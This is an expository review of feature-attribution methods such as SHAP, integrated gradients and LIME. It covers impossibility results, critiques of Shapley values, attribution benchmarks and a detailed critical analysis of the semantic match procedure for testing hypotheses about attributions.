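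The theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function and baseline values. Integrated gradients and marginal SHAP satisfy both, but LIME doesn't satisfy completeness. Conditional SHAP violates linearity when features are dependent, because it credits features that the model ignores.

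The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its value in the input, and that some baseline values lie outside the neighbourhood. It further assumes that the possible models include functions that behave as either claim requires inside the neighbourhood and consist of a few linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

Under these conditions, every rule for drawing conclusions from the attributions satisfies

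specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Guessing achieves this limit. A coin toss gives a specificity and a sensitivity of ½ each, and always rejecting the first claim gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. The limit also means that a rule with a guaranteed specificity of 90% has a guaranteed sensitivity of at most 10%.

### Changing the model away from the input

The proof works because an attribution depends on the model's output at the baseline, which may be far from the input. Suppose a credit model uses only income and outputs 10 for an applicant whose income is 5. The baseline income is 0. Under linearity and completeness, income's attribution is the whole difference between the outputs at 5 and 0, which is 10 minus the output at 0.

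Suppose one model's output rises from 9 to 11 as income goes from 4 to 6, while another's falls from 11 to 9. Neither condition restricts the output at an income of 0, so we can set it to 7 in both models and draw a straight line from there to the required output at income 4. Income then has an attribution of 3 in both models, although extra income helps the applicant in the first and hurts in the second. By choosing a different output at 0, we could have given income an attribution of 0, −20 or any other number in either model.

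Bilodeau and colleagues prove in general that, for any behaviour near the input and any number, some model has that behaviour and that number as its attribution. Models that behave differently near the input can therefore have the same attributions, and no rule based on attributions alone can distinguish them. The gradient distinguishes the two credit models, since the slope is 1 in the first and −1 in the second. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that one can always tell from the gradient whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the neighbourhood is small enough.

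Such failures also occur outside specially constructed pairs of models. For the function ax² − x at x = 1, with baseline values of −0.8 and 0.8 in equal numbers, the slope is 2a − 1 and the attribution is 0.36a − 1, so their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and about 2.8. If a comes from a standard normal distribution, this happens about 31% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues derive error rates between a quarter and a half for a family of functions like this one.

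The theorem is about what users can infer from attribution methods that are both complete and linear. Some later accounts misstate it. Sarpong and Commey, for example, cite it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements together, but completeness and linearity are compatible, since SHAP and integrated gradients have both. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) does prove a conflict between requirements. When features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rank them differently, and no ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here describes the ranking, not the sum of the attributions. Averaging attributions over many models makes the ranking stable but gives up completeness within groups of correlated features.

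### Experiments with trained networks

A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether attributions are more informative for models produced by ordinary training. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs). They computed attributions for 20 test inputs per network and used them to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would give the higher output (the recourse task) and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature (the spurious-feature task). They found the correct answers by running the network on 20 copies of the input, with the feature moved by up to 10% of its range in either direction.

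SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost all the experiments. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and the slope version of LIME did much better than chance on only some of the tabular tasks. On images, every method was near chance.

The recourse results are weaker evidence against SHAP than they appear. The test predicts that the output will rise with a feature if the feature's attribution exceeds a threshold. But in a linear model, a feature's SHAP value has the opposite sign to its weight when the feature is below its average. With a threshold of zero and values spread evenly around the average, the test would be right only half the time, even though dividing the SHAP value by the feature's difference from its average would recover the weight exactly. This sign reversal probably also helps explain why integrated gradients did better when the baseline set every feature to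 its minimum instead of its average. No feature is below its minimum, so in a linear model the attribution then has the same sign as the weight.

Still, Bilodeau and colleagues cite published studies in which researchers read attributions this way, so the experiments measure the reliability of a real practice. The theorem doesn't depend on this test, since it covers every possible rule, including one that divides by the distance.

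### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns the attributions for one input and claims about the effect of small changes to a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients directly address a different question, how to divide the difference between a prediction and its baseline, which the theorem doesn't affect. In the credit example, an attribution of 3 is correct for both models because the applicant scores 3 points more than someone with no income.

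Extra knowledge can also make an attribution informative. If the user knows that the model is linear and the feature isn't at its baseline value, the attribution determines the feature's slope. The theorem doesn't cover patterns in attributions across a dataset, which semantic match uses.

For questions about small changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs. Suppose the user wants to know whether moving a feature by up to δ can change the output by at least ε, and the slope never exceeds L. A change of that size can't hide in an arbitrarily narrow interval, so random trials will eventually find it. With n trials, the test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

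1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ.

Five trials give a sensitivity of about 92% for a 1% change in the output, a 5% range in the feature and a maximum slope of 1. In the experiments on tabular data, SHAP used 500 coalitions with 100 baseline rows each, or 50,000 model inputs per explanation.

The number of trials needed rises exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, answering the same question takes roughly 20,000 trials. The guarantee also requires a bound on the slope, which users of a large network rarely know. But checking one feature at a time is often practical. A refused borrower who wants to know whether a smaller loan would help can have the bank run the model again with the smaller amount.

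### Attribution methods as local approximations

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) offers a way to predict where an attribution method will fail. It treats these methods as local approximations, which replace the model with a simpler function in some neighbourhood. The methods differ in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure the error. This view fits the earlier observations that changing LIME's weights turns it into Kernel SHAP and changing LIME's samples turns it into SmoothGrad.

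Example B shows that an approximation can be accurate for some inputs and poor for others. At a = 1 and b = 2, the gradient gives the approximation 4 + 4(a − 1) + 4(b − 2). If b rises to 2.1, this predicts 4.4, close to the true output of 4.41, but at the baseline (0, 0) it predicts −8 instead of 0. SHAP's approximation adds 2 for each feature present and makes no prediction for b = 2.1. It is exact for the full input and the baseline, but predicts 2 instead of 0 when only one feature is present.

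Han and colleagues prove that every such method has some neighbourhood where its approximation doesn't match the model. This alone is not a strong objection, since a linear formula can't match a curved function everywhere, and a user can choose the method whose neighbourhood suits the question. More troubling, Bilodeau and colleagues show that SHAP and integrated gradients can fail near the input being explained, where most users would expect them to be accurate.

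### Shapley values as a measure of importance

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) object to SHAP on different grounds. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, they argue that both ways of handling absent features cause serious problems.

With conditional values, an analyst has to decide which features count as players, and adding a redundant one changes the credit of all the others. Suppose that knowing features A and B together raises the expected output by 4, while knowing either one alone leaves it unchanged. Each gets 2. If the analyst adds C, an exact copy of B, the conditional values become 8/3 for A and 2/3 each for B and C. B and its copy together get only 4/3, although C adds no information. If B were a sensitive feature such as ethnicity, its share would fall from a half to a sixth, so two fairness audits of the same model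 could reach different conclusions.

Marginal values avoid this but depend on the model's output for unrealistic inputs, which leaves them open to manipulation. Kumar and colleagues cite an attack by Slack and colleagues (2020), who built models that discriminate illegally on real inputs but not on the artificial inputs that Kernel SHAP generates, so the attributions make the models look fair.

One reply is that publishing the list of features and the value function removes much of the ambiguity. Asymmetric Shapley values are a more technical remedy. If C is known to be a consequence of B, they give C zero credit and leave the credit of A and B unchanged. Kumar and colleagues reply that the attributions then depend heavily on how much causal knowledge the analyst has.

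*WeightedSHAP* questions another part of the Shapley formula, which gives the same total weight to coalitions of every size. This can be a poor choice if a feature's effect is more informative when many, or few, other features are present. The paper's method changes these weights but still averages a feature's contributions.

None of these replies helps against deliberate manipulation. An auditor who suspects it should compare the model's decisions for real applicants instead of relying on marginal attributions. But rejecting all uses of Shapley values would go too far. Kumar and colleagues allow for narrow settings with a clear interpretation, and a comparison with one well-chosen applicant, as in the loan example by Sundararajan and Najmi, seems to be such a setting.

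### Irrelevant features with high attributions

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compare Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. A set of features counts as an explanation if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever the other features are, and removing any feature from the set would break that guarantee. A feature is relevant if at least one explanation contains it.

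In one of their examples, a classifier returns x₂ if x₁ is 1, and x₃ if x₁ is 0. For the input (1, 0, 1) it returns 0. Fixing x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 guarantees this result, and no other minimal set of feature values does, so x₃ is irrelevant. With all eight possible inputs equally likely, the Shapley values are −¼ for x₁, −⅜ for x₂ and +⅛ for x₃. The irrelevant feature gets a nonzero Shapley value because it would have determined the output if x₁ had been 0.

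Huang and Marques-Silva also found classifiers for which an irrelevant feature ranks above a relevant one, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that this can happen in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

If a model can output numbers other than 0 and 1, two features are enough to show the problem. Suppose a model returns 1 whenever x₁ = 1. If x₁ = 0, it returns 0 when x₂ = 1 and 4 when x₂ = 0. The four possible inputs are equally common, so the average output is 1.5. The input to explain is (1, 1).

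| Features present | Average output |
|---|---|
| neither | 1.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 |
| both | 1 |

Adding x₁ first lowers the output by 0.5, and adding it second raises the output by 0.5, so its SHAP value, the average of the two, is 0. The SHAP value of x₂ is −0.5. Yet x₁ = 1 guarantees the output whatever the value of x₂.

The natural reply is that relevance and SHAP values measure different things. SHAP compares the prediction with an average that includes the output of 4, which cannot occur when x₂ = 1. If the baseline is (0, 1) instead, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0, which agrees with the logical analysis. Relevance also has drawbacks as a measure of importance, since it does not distinguish a feature that could change the output enormously from one that could change it only slightly in a rare case.

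The examples nevertheless show that a SHAP ranking should not be read as a list of the features that determined the prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva propose a score based on all the explanations of a prediction, so that irrelevant features get zero and relevant ones get a nonzero score. Computing it requires finding every explanation, which they acknowledge will be difficult for complex models.

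### Randomised-model checks

An attribution that explains what a model has learned should change when the learning is undone. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed two checks based on this idea. One replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, usually layer by layer, and compares the heatmaps before and after. The other trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels and compares its heatmaps with the original network's. If the heatmaps hardly differ, they can't be evidence of what the original network learned.

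Passing these checks is a weak requirement. The plain gradient changes when the weights do, but it still misses features whose effect has levelled off. Similar heatmaps also need careful interpretation, because integrated gradients multiplies each average slope by the pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, the outline of a bright object can therefore remain visible even if the slopes are random.

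Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran a related test with trained networks. They added a translucent watermark to photographs of cats and dogs. In one training set, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had the watermark, so it helped tell them apart. In a second set, half of each had it, and in a third set, none did. Networks trained on the first set relied on the watermark, since their score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative, on a standard accuracy scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

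Five methods, including integrated gradients and GradientSHAP, gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whichever training set the network had learned from. The watermark's presence in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance. Whether the network had learned to treat the watermark as a clue or as noise explained only 2% to 3%. The heatmaps resembled the output of an edge-detection filter, which uses no network.

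Clark and colleagues conclude that the attributions depend mainly on the image and are largely independent of the model. Their results don't fully support this. The networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on test images where watermarks were more common on dogs, so the watermark affected their outputs, and an attribution that gives it some credit could be faithful. A network trained on uninformative watermarks may also process them in order to ignore them. The study shows that a bright watermark in a heatmap is poor evidence that the network learned it as a clue to the class. Removing the watermark and running the network again would be a more direct test.

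### Benchmarks with known answers

Researchers can also test attribution methods on tasks where they know the correct attributions. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* modified datasets to create such tasks and found several deficiencies in saliency maps and other methods. Two benchmarks from 2026 cover more of the methods discussed here.

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) uses three generated datasets with 20 features, of which only five or six affect the label. The label follows a linear rule in the first dataset, follows a nonlinear rule in the second, and depends mainly on products of features in the third. The correct attribution is the slope of the rule times the feature's distance from its average, ignoring the sign. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) uses a network trained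 on three features with 101 possible values each. There, the correct attribution is the change in the network's output when a feature goes down by one step.

The table shows rank correlations with the correct attributions for the first benchmark and a similarity score (1 is perfect) for the second. Scores can be compared only within a column.

| Method | Katakam: linear | Katakam: nonlinear | Katakam: products | Miró-Nicolau and colleagues: table |
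|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 | 0.601 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 | 0.642 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 | 0.560 |
| Gradient times input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 | – |
| Gradient | – | – | – | 0.980 |

Of these methods, LIME did best on the linear rule and worst on the other two, as expected, since it fits a linear formula. Katakam's own method, which filters out directions in which the gradient rarely varies, had higher correlations on all three datasets (0.707, 0.516 and 0.534).

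The definition of the correct answer strongly affects both rankings. The gradient's score of 0.980 is almost guaranteed, because the change over one small step is nearly the slope. SHAP and integrated gradients measure the difference from a baseline, so a low score here doesn't mean they computed that difference badly. Katakam's correct answers come from the rule that generated the data, not from the networks. SHAP gave 41% of its attribution to irrelevant features on the nonlinear dataset, but the networks had fitted their noisy training labels perfectly and probably used those features to some extent, so that part of the attribution may be faithful to the networks.

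Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also tested silhouettes of artificial birds, where the correct answer is the effect of removing a part such as a wing. All six methods had similarity scores between 0.29 and 0.38. On time series made from the birds' outlines, Kernel SHAP scored 0.007 and LIME 0.442. Kernel SHAP treated each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature, but the correct answer was about whole segments. Its score therefore reflects the choice of features as well as the method.

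Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, averaged each feature's attributions over inputs with similar values of that feature to get a curve, then added up the curves to predict the model's output for new inputs. Across 13 real datasets and four types of model, the SHAP curves explained 79.8% of the variation in the model's output, and the LIME curves explained 54.0%. Shuffling the values within each curve made the predictions worse than always guessing the average output.

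Much of SHAP's success comes from the feature values themselves. When Selbæk and Hammer averaged the model's predictions instead of the attributions, and used a regression to rescale the curves, the result explained 78.1% of the variation. SHAP explained 82.3% under the same procedure, so the attributions added only a little information. Selbæk and Hammer also found that some popular measures of explanation quality are unreliable, because those that reward simple or sparse explanations rated damaged explanations above intact ones.

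These results are compatible with the impossibility theorem, because Selbæk and Hammer used attributions from many inputs instead of one.

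## How semantic match tests a hypothesis with SHAP values

Semantic match is a procedure for checking the conclusions people draw from feature attributions. For example, people often see the same object highlighted in a few heatmaps and conclude that the network recognises that object. To check this, the user states the conclusion as a precise hypothesis, and two scores measure how well the attributions across a dataset fit it.

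### Seeing a concept in a heatmap

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses a photograph of a husky to show how this kind of conclusion can go wrong. The photograph has two heatmaps, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The husky heatmap looks convincing because it highlights the dog's snout and a paw, but the flute heatmap looks almost identical. Heatmaps show which pixels matter to a score, but not what the network does with them. Rudin also criticises the habit of showing only the heatmap for the correct class, which hides cases like the flute.

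Studies with human participants suggest that the problem is common. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people looked at images with their heatmaps and judged which of two concepts mattered more to the network. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps. Heatmaps sometimes improved people's performance but more often had no effect on it. They also led people to agree with a model even when it was wrong. Researchers make similar mistakes. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) surveyed how they use heatmaps to study game-playing agents and found interpretations that no experiment could refute, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy.

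Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs, makes such mistakes more likely. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, studied it in an experiment with SHAP values. They asked 153 real-estate experts to estimate how much an apartment's city, its balcony and the share of Green voters in its district add to or subtract from its price. One group saw a model's price predictions with SHAP values, and then everyone estimated the contributions again. In the new estimates, people gave a SHAP value a weight of 0.30 if its sign contradicted their earlier estimate and 0.47 if it agreed. When they had been confident in the earlier estimate, the weights were 0.15 and 0.45. When they had been less confident, the difference was not statistically significant.

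These experts were learning about the housing market rather than checking a model, so the study is only indirect evidence about people who inspect models. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) is even less direct evidence, because its 28 pathology experts saw an AI system's estimates of the percentage of tumour cells without any heatmap. They followed the system more closely when its estimate was near their own earlier, mistaken estimate.

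### Low-level and high-level features

In *Semantic match*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2023) trace the problem with heatmaps to the difference between low-level and high-level features. A low-level feature is a single entry of the input, such as one pixel or one blood-pressure reading. A high-level feature is a pattern across several entries that people have a concept for, such as a dog's head. If SHAP marks systolic blood pressure as the main reason for a patient's risk score, a clinician knows what the attribution refers to. A single pixel has no such meaning, so someone looking at a heatmap has to recognise a pattern in it, and the network may be responding to a different pattern in the same pixels.

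Tables have high-level features too. For example, two laboratory values, eGFR and serum creatinine, can together indicate a stage of kidney damage. But large attributions for both do not show that a model combines them as a doctor would. Clinicians can also misread attributions for low-level features with familiar names, for example by taking the attribution for blood pressure as the effect of lowering the patient's blood pressure.

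Cinà and colleagues say an explanation has semantic match if it occurs in exactly the cases that fit the user's interpretation of it. Suppose a heatmap seems to highlight a dog's tail. The user should check whether similar heatmaps also highlight tails, and whether images with tails produce similar heatmaps. A picture without a tail that produced the same heatmap would count against the interpretation. Their first paper on semantic match contained no experiments. In their second, they turned the idea into a procedure and tried it with SHAP.

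### What semantic match takes from ExSum

In *ExSum*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) had already developed a way to test general claims about the attributions of single words. An ExSum rule has a condition that selects the words it applies to and a range in which their attributions should lie. In one example, a language model correctly classifies a film review as positive, and the word "memorable" has a SHAP value of 0.48, the highest in the sentence. A reader might conclude that the model always gives strongly positive words large attributions. The corresponding rule is that words more positive than "memorable" have SHAP values between 0.48 and 1.

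Zhou and colleagues score a rule in three ways. Coverage is the share of all words that the rule applies to, here 1.6%. Validity is the share of those words whose attributions lie in the range, here only 3.1%. Sharpness is the probability that an attribution drawn at random from all words lies outside the range, so widening the range lowers sharpness. To raise validity to 90%, they had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1, which reduced sharpness from 99.8% to 28.6%. The rule is then almost uninformative, because about 71% of all attributions lie in that range.

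They also imitated users who generalise from a few explanations using a prior belief, for example that more positive words get higher attributions. The resulting rules had low validity.

Semantic match keeps ExSum's division between a condition and an expected attribution but extends it to high-level features. Cinà and colleagues consider validity too coarse because it only counts how many attributions fall on each side of a cutoff. Suppose a hypothesis requires attributions of at least 0.3, and seven of ten cases have 0.8. Validity is 70% whether the other three have 0.25, just below the cutoff, or −0.9, which would mean the feature strongly lowered the output. They therefore propose two scores based on distances between attributions.

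### The procedure

As an illustration, Cinà and colleagues describe a model that classifies road images as safe or dangerous. The hypothesis is that when an image contains a pedestrian and a zebra crossing, the model gives the crossing considerable importance. A test of this hypothesis could go as follows:

1. State when the hypothesis applies (condition A). The image must have labelled boxes around both a pedestrian and a zebra crossing.
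2. State what the attribution should then look like (condition B). The crossing's box must contain at least 80% of the image's total contribution.
3. Choose a distance between attributions that reflects the hypothesis. Comparing heatmaps pixel by pixel would not work, because the crossing is in a different place in each image. The difference between the crossing's shares in two images avoids this problem.
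4. Choose a reference case that meets both A and B.
5. Compute the median distance of the attributions from that of the reference case. A low value means that at least half of them are similar to it.
6. Compute the match AUC. This is the probability that a random case meeting both conditions is closer to the reference than a random case meeting A but not B.

The table applies this to five invented images that meet A, with two different reference cases. Distances are in percentage points.

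| Crossing's share | Meets B? | Distance from a reference at 81% | Distance from a reference at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | yes | 17 | 3 |
| 90% | yes | 9 | 5 |
| 85% | yes | 4 | 10 |
| 78% | no | 3 | 17 |
| 10% | no | 71 | 85 |
| **Median distance** | | **9** | **10** |
| **Match AUC** | | **0.5** | **1** |

With the reference at 81%, the closest image is the one at 78%, which fails B. Only three of the six pairs of a conforming and a non-conforming image are in the right order, so the match AUC is no better than chance. With the reference at 95%, all six are in the right order. Because the choice of reference matters so much, Cinà and colleagues repeated the calculation with many reference cases in their image and text experiments and reported the spread of the results.

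In an earlier version of the paper, from July 2023, Cinà and colleagues also tried a fixed limit on the distance. On their synthetic table, with a limit of 0.05, every case within the limit satisfied the hypothesis, but only 2.5% of the satisfying cases were within it. With a limit of 0.2, 66% of the cases within the limit satisfied the hypothesis, and 42% of the satisfying cases were within it. The match AUC does not require choosing a limit.

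The new scores do not always fix validity's weakness. In the example with ten cases, a reference at 0.8 gives a median distance of 0 and a match AUC of 1, whether the three failing cases are at 0.25 or at −0.9. The median does not depend on how far away a minority of cases is, and the AUC depends only on the order of the distances.

### The synthetic table

The first experiment uses Example A with a third feature. Each row has two normally distributed numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a switch, x₃. The label is 1 if

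x₁x₃ − (1 − x₃)x₁ + x₂

is positive, so a negative x₁ makes a label of 1 more likely when the switch is off. A random forest learned to separate the two labels perfectly. The hypothesis was that if x₁ is negative and x₃ is 0 (condition A), the SHAP value of x₁ is positive (condition B).

Cinà and colleagues first calculated the Euclidean distance between cases from all three SHAP values. With one reference case, the median distance was 0.20 and the match AUC was 0.99. Some cases were far from the reference only because of x₂, which has nothing to do with the hypothesis. When they left x₂ out, the median distance fell to 0.09 and the match AUC to 0.92. They concluded that the match was reasonable and that the distance should depend on the hypothesis.

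This advice is sensible, but the lower median distance is weak evidence for it. Leaving a feature out of a Euclidean distance can never increase the distance between two cases, so the median could not have risen. The match AUC, which could have moved in either direction, got worse.

The hypothesis is also an imperfect test of whether the model has learned the interaction. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables, the switch is on half of the time, and a model reproduces the rule exactly. With the marginal value function, the SHAP value of x₁ is then negative in 3 out of 16 cases that meet A. One such case is x₁ = −0.5, x₂ = −1. With the switch off and x₁ unknown, the output would be 1 with a probability of 16%, but the actual x₁ rules this out. The SHAP value of x₁ is about −0.05. The model therefore satisfies the hypothesis in only 81% of the cases that meet A, even though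 it has learned the interaction perfectly.

It is also unclear what the two match AUCs measure. In the July 2023 version, a case satisfied the hypothesis if x₁ was negative and x₃ was 0, regardless of its attributions. The revision that Cinà and colleagues posted in February 2024 also requires a positive SHAP value for x₁ and compares only cases that meet A, yet all four scores are unchanged. Such different comparisons are unlikely to give the same results, so the later description probably doesn't match the calculation.

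Under the earlier definition, the inputs determine which cases count and the attributions determine the distances, so a high match AUC shows that the inputs and attributions are related. Under the later definition, the attributions determine both the cases and the distances, so a high AUC does not by itself show this.

### Shapes and photographs

The second experiment uses MALeViC, a set of computer-generated images of coloured shapes. Cinà and colleagues selected images of squares and rectangles with exactly one red shape, and trained a small convolutional network on 4,800 of them to decide whether the red shape is big or small for its image. It counts as big if its area exceeds

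Max − k(Max − Min),

where Max and Min are the areas of the biggest and smallest shapes and k is a random number around 0.29. The network was right 91.5% of the time.

They measured the red shape's share of each image's total SHAP contribution and tested four hypotheses:

- the share is at least 10%;
- the share is at least 10% and the prediction is correct;
- the share is under 5% and the prediction is correct;
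- the share is under 5% and the prediction is wrong.

All four had high match AUCs, and the typical median distance was about 6 percentage points. Cinà and colleagues then repeated the test for the red, biggest and smallest shapes together, with cutoffs of 30% and 15%. The match AUCs were again high, although those for "at least 30%" varied a lot between reference cases. The median distances were roughly 10 to 20 points. Together, the three shapes tended to get less than half of the total. Since only these three determine the label, Cinà and colleagues concluded that the network relies on spurious correlations.

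The median distance supports part of this argument. If the reference share is under 5% and the median distance is 6 points, the red shape's share is under 11% in at least half of the images. But the median does not limit how large the share can be in the rest, so it cannot establish the paper's claim that the red shape's contribution is limited in all images.

The third experiment uses VOC2006, a set of photographs with labelled boxes around vehicles, people and animals. A network of the same design was trained to tell whether a photograph contains a vehicle, and reached an accuracy of 87.6%. The hypotheses again concerned the share of the contribution inside the target objects' boxes, now with a range of cutoffs. The median distance was about 45 points for both "at least 90%" and "under 10%". A typical photograph's share is therefore about 45 points below 90% and about 45 points above 10%,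 so it must be around half.

Cinà and colleagues infer that this network focuses on the objects, as it should, and that "the context plays no role". The second claim does not follow, because if about half of the contribution is inside the boxes, the rest is outside them.

### The biased and unbiased question-answering models

The fourth experiment is the most convincing because it compares two models with a known difference. It uses SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short texts. Cinà and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the language model BERT on questions whose answers were always in the first sentence, which earlier research had shown to produce a biased model. They fine-tuned a second copy on about the same number of questions with answers spread over the text. The biased model did well on questions with first-sentence answers but poorly on the standard validation set, while the unbiased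 model did about equally well on both.

BERT predicts where an answer starts and ends. For each text, Cinà and colleagues added up the SHAP values within each sentence for both predictions, normalised them and averaged the two results. They left out the words of the question, and excluded about 10% of the validation set because of a bug in the SHAP software. The main hypothesis was that the first sentence receives at least a set percentage of the contribution, which they varied from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.

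For the biased model, the median distance was low and stable up to a cutoff of 50%, where it reached its minimum, and then rose to about 0.4. For the unbiased model, the median distance rose with the cutoff and varied much more between reference cases. The match AUC dropped at a cutoff of 50% for the biased model and was low at 10% for the unbiased one. The AUC drops where the cutoff splits a dense cluster of cases, because cases just above and just below the cutoff are then about equally close to the reference. The first sentence's share was usually more than half for the biased model and between 10% and 20% for the unbiased one.

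Two further hypotheses helped to show where the models differed. When the answer was outside the first sentence and the prediction was wrong, the first sentence still often accounted for around half of the contribution in the biased model. The two models had similar scores, as they should, when the answer was in the first sentence and the prediction was correct.

The procedure therefore distinguished the two models correctly. The new scores may not have been needed, however, because Cinà and colleagues also provide a histogram of the first sentence's share, which shows the same difference without a reference case or a distance. A harder test would use a model with a weaker bias, or one whose bias the experimenters did not know in advance.

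### When the match AUC has to be 1

In the image and text experiments, condition B is a cutoff on a share, and the distance is the difference between two such shares. These definitions can determine the match AUC before anyone runs the model.

Suppose the hypothesis is "under 5% of the contribution" and the reference case has a share of 2%. Every case that meets the hypothesis has a share from 0% to just under 5%, so it is less than 3 percentage points from the reference. Every case that fails is at least 3 points away. The conforming cases are therefore always closer, and the match AUC is 1. The same is true for any reference share up to 2.5%, apart from a possible tie at exactly 2.5%. This result doesn't depend on the model or on how accurate the attributions are.

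Random shares spread evenly between 0% and 100% would also pass this test. Half of the possible reference cases would give a match AUC of 1, and the rest at least 0.97. The high match AUCs for "under 5%" on MALeViC are therefore no evidence that the network ignores the red shape. For hypotheses of the form "at least", the match AUC is 1 whenever the reference is at least halfway from the cutoff to the highest share in the data.

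The median distance doesn't follow from arithmetic in the same way. With the random shares and a reference at 2%, it would be 48 points, compared with about 6 on MALeViC. But condition B affects it only through the choice of reference, and when the distance is a difference between shares, the user learns little from it beyond the typical share.

Semantic match also lacks an equivalent of ExSum's sharpness, which would expose an empty hypothesis such as "at least 0% of the contribution". Cinà and colleagues define sharpness differently, as the proportion of cases with the expected attribution that also meet condition A. This proportion does not penalise a wide range.

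One remedy is to choose the target cases without using attributions, as the July 2023 version does. For the zebra crossing, these could be the images in which painting over the crossing changes the model's output. A match AUC well above 0.5 would then mean the attributions carry information about what the model does.

### Absolute and signed shares

Cinà and colleagues describe the share differently in words and in formulas. In the text on the image experiments, they describe adding up the absolute SHAP values in a box and dividing by the total for the image. The formulas contain no absolute values, so positive and negative contributions keep their signs when they are added.

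Absolute and signed shares can differ greatly. Suppose the SHAP values of an object's pixels sum to +3, those of the background sum to −2, and neither region mixes positive and negative values. The object's share is 60% with absolute values and 300% with signed ones. By completeness, SHAP values sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction, so signed shares become very large when that difference is close to zero and are undefined when it is zero.

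Signed shares can also be negative, so a match AUC of 1 is no longer guaranteed for "under 5%". A share of −50% meets that condition but is 52 points from a reference at 2%. The shares for the images probably use absolute values, because an appendix describes them again for the photographs. For SQuAD, the description mentions only a normalised sum of contributions, so the shares may be signed.

### A spurious cue or a diffuse attribution

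Even a correctly measured low share doesn't show that a network relies on a spurious cue. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels and the red shape covers 300 of them, each with a SHAP value of +1 in arbitrary units. Half of the other 9,700 pixels have a value of +0.6 and half have −0.6. These background values cancel, so the red shape accounts for the whole difference between the prediction and the baseline. But its share of the total absolute SHAP value is only 300 out of 6,120, or 4.9%, which satisfies the hypothesis "under 5%".

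Sampling error can produce a background like this, because taking absolute values makes positive and negative errors add up rather than cancel. Cinà and colleagues report which version of the SHAP software they used for the images, but not the algorithm, the baseline data or an estimate of the error, so readers cannot tell how much of the background's share is noise.

An object's share of the contribution also depends on its size. If every pixel had the same absolute attribution, an object covering 3% of the image would get 3% of the contribution, and one covering half would get half. Objects in photographs are often larger than the small shapes in MALeViC, which could contribute to the difference in shares even if both networks spread their attributions equally widely. Dividing each object's share of the contribution by its share of the area would reduce this problem.

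A contribution from outside the red, biggest and smallest shapes in MALeViC isn't necessarily spurious. Suppose k is 0.29, the biggest and smallest shapes have areas of 100 and 20, and the red shape has an area of 80. The threshold is 76.8, so the red shape is big. If a fourth shape's area grows from 60 to 130, it becomes the biggest, the threshold rises to 98.1 and the red shape is now small. A network has to process the fourth shape to determine that it isn't the biggest, so SHAP may correctly give that shape some credit.

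The MALeViC network may well use a spurious cue, but finding it requires changing the images. One could move the shapes without resizing them, or alter the background, and see whether the prediction changes. Neither edit affects the correct label, so a changed prediction would be direct evidence of a fault.

The procedure also allows the bias it is supposed to prevent, because the user chooses the hypothesis, the cutoff and the distance, and can revise them after seeing the scores. Cinà and colleagues changed the distance for the synthetic table after looking at a histogram, and tested the second set of MALeViC hypotheses in response to the results of the first. To guard against this bias, Zhou and colleagues wrote and tuned their film-review rules on 300 sentences and evaluated them on another 1,910. Users of semantic match could split their data in the same way. All four experiments tested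 models rather than users, so a study with human participants would still have to establish whether people who use the procedure draw fewer false conclusions than people who only look at heatmaps.

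## Whether semantic match works with other attribution methods

Cinà and colleagues present semantic match as a procedure that can in principle use any local attribution method. They define such a method as one that takes a model, an input and its label and returns a list of numbers, and every later step of the procedure uses only those numbers. An earlier paper by Cinà and colleagues lists SHAP, LIME, saliency maps and integrated gradients as popular methods of this kind. But they used SHAP in all four semantic-match experiments because it is so common, and left other methods to future work. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a version that uses another method.

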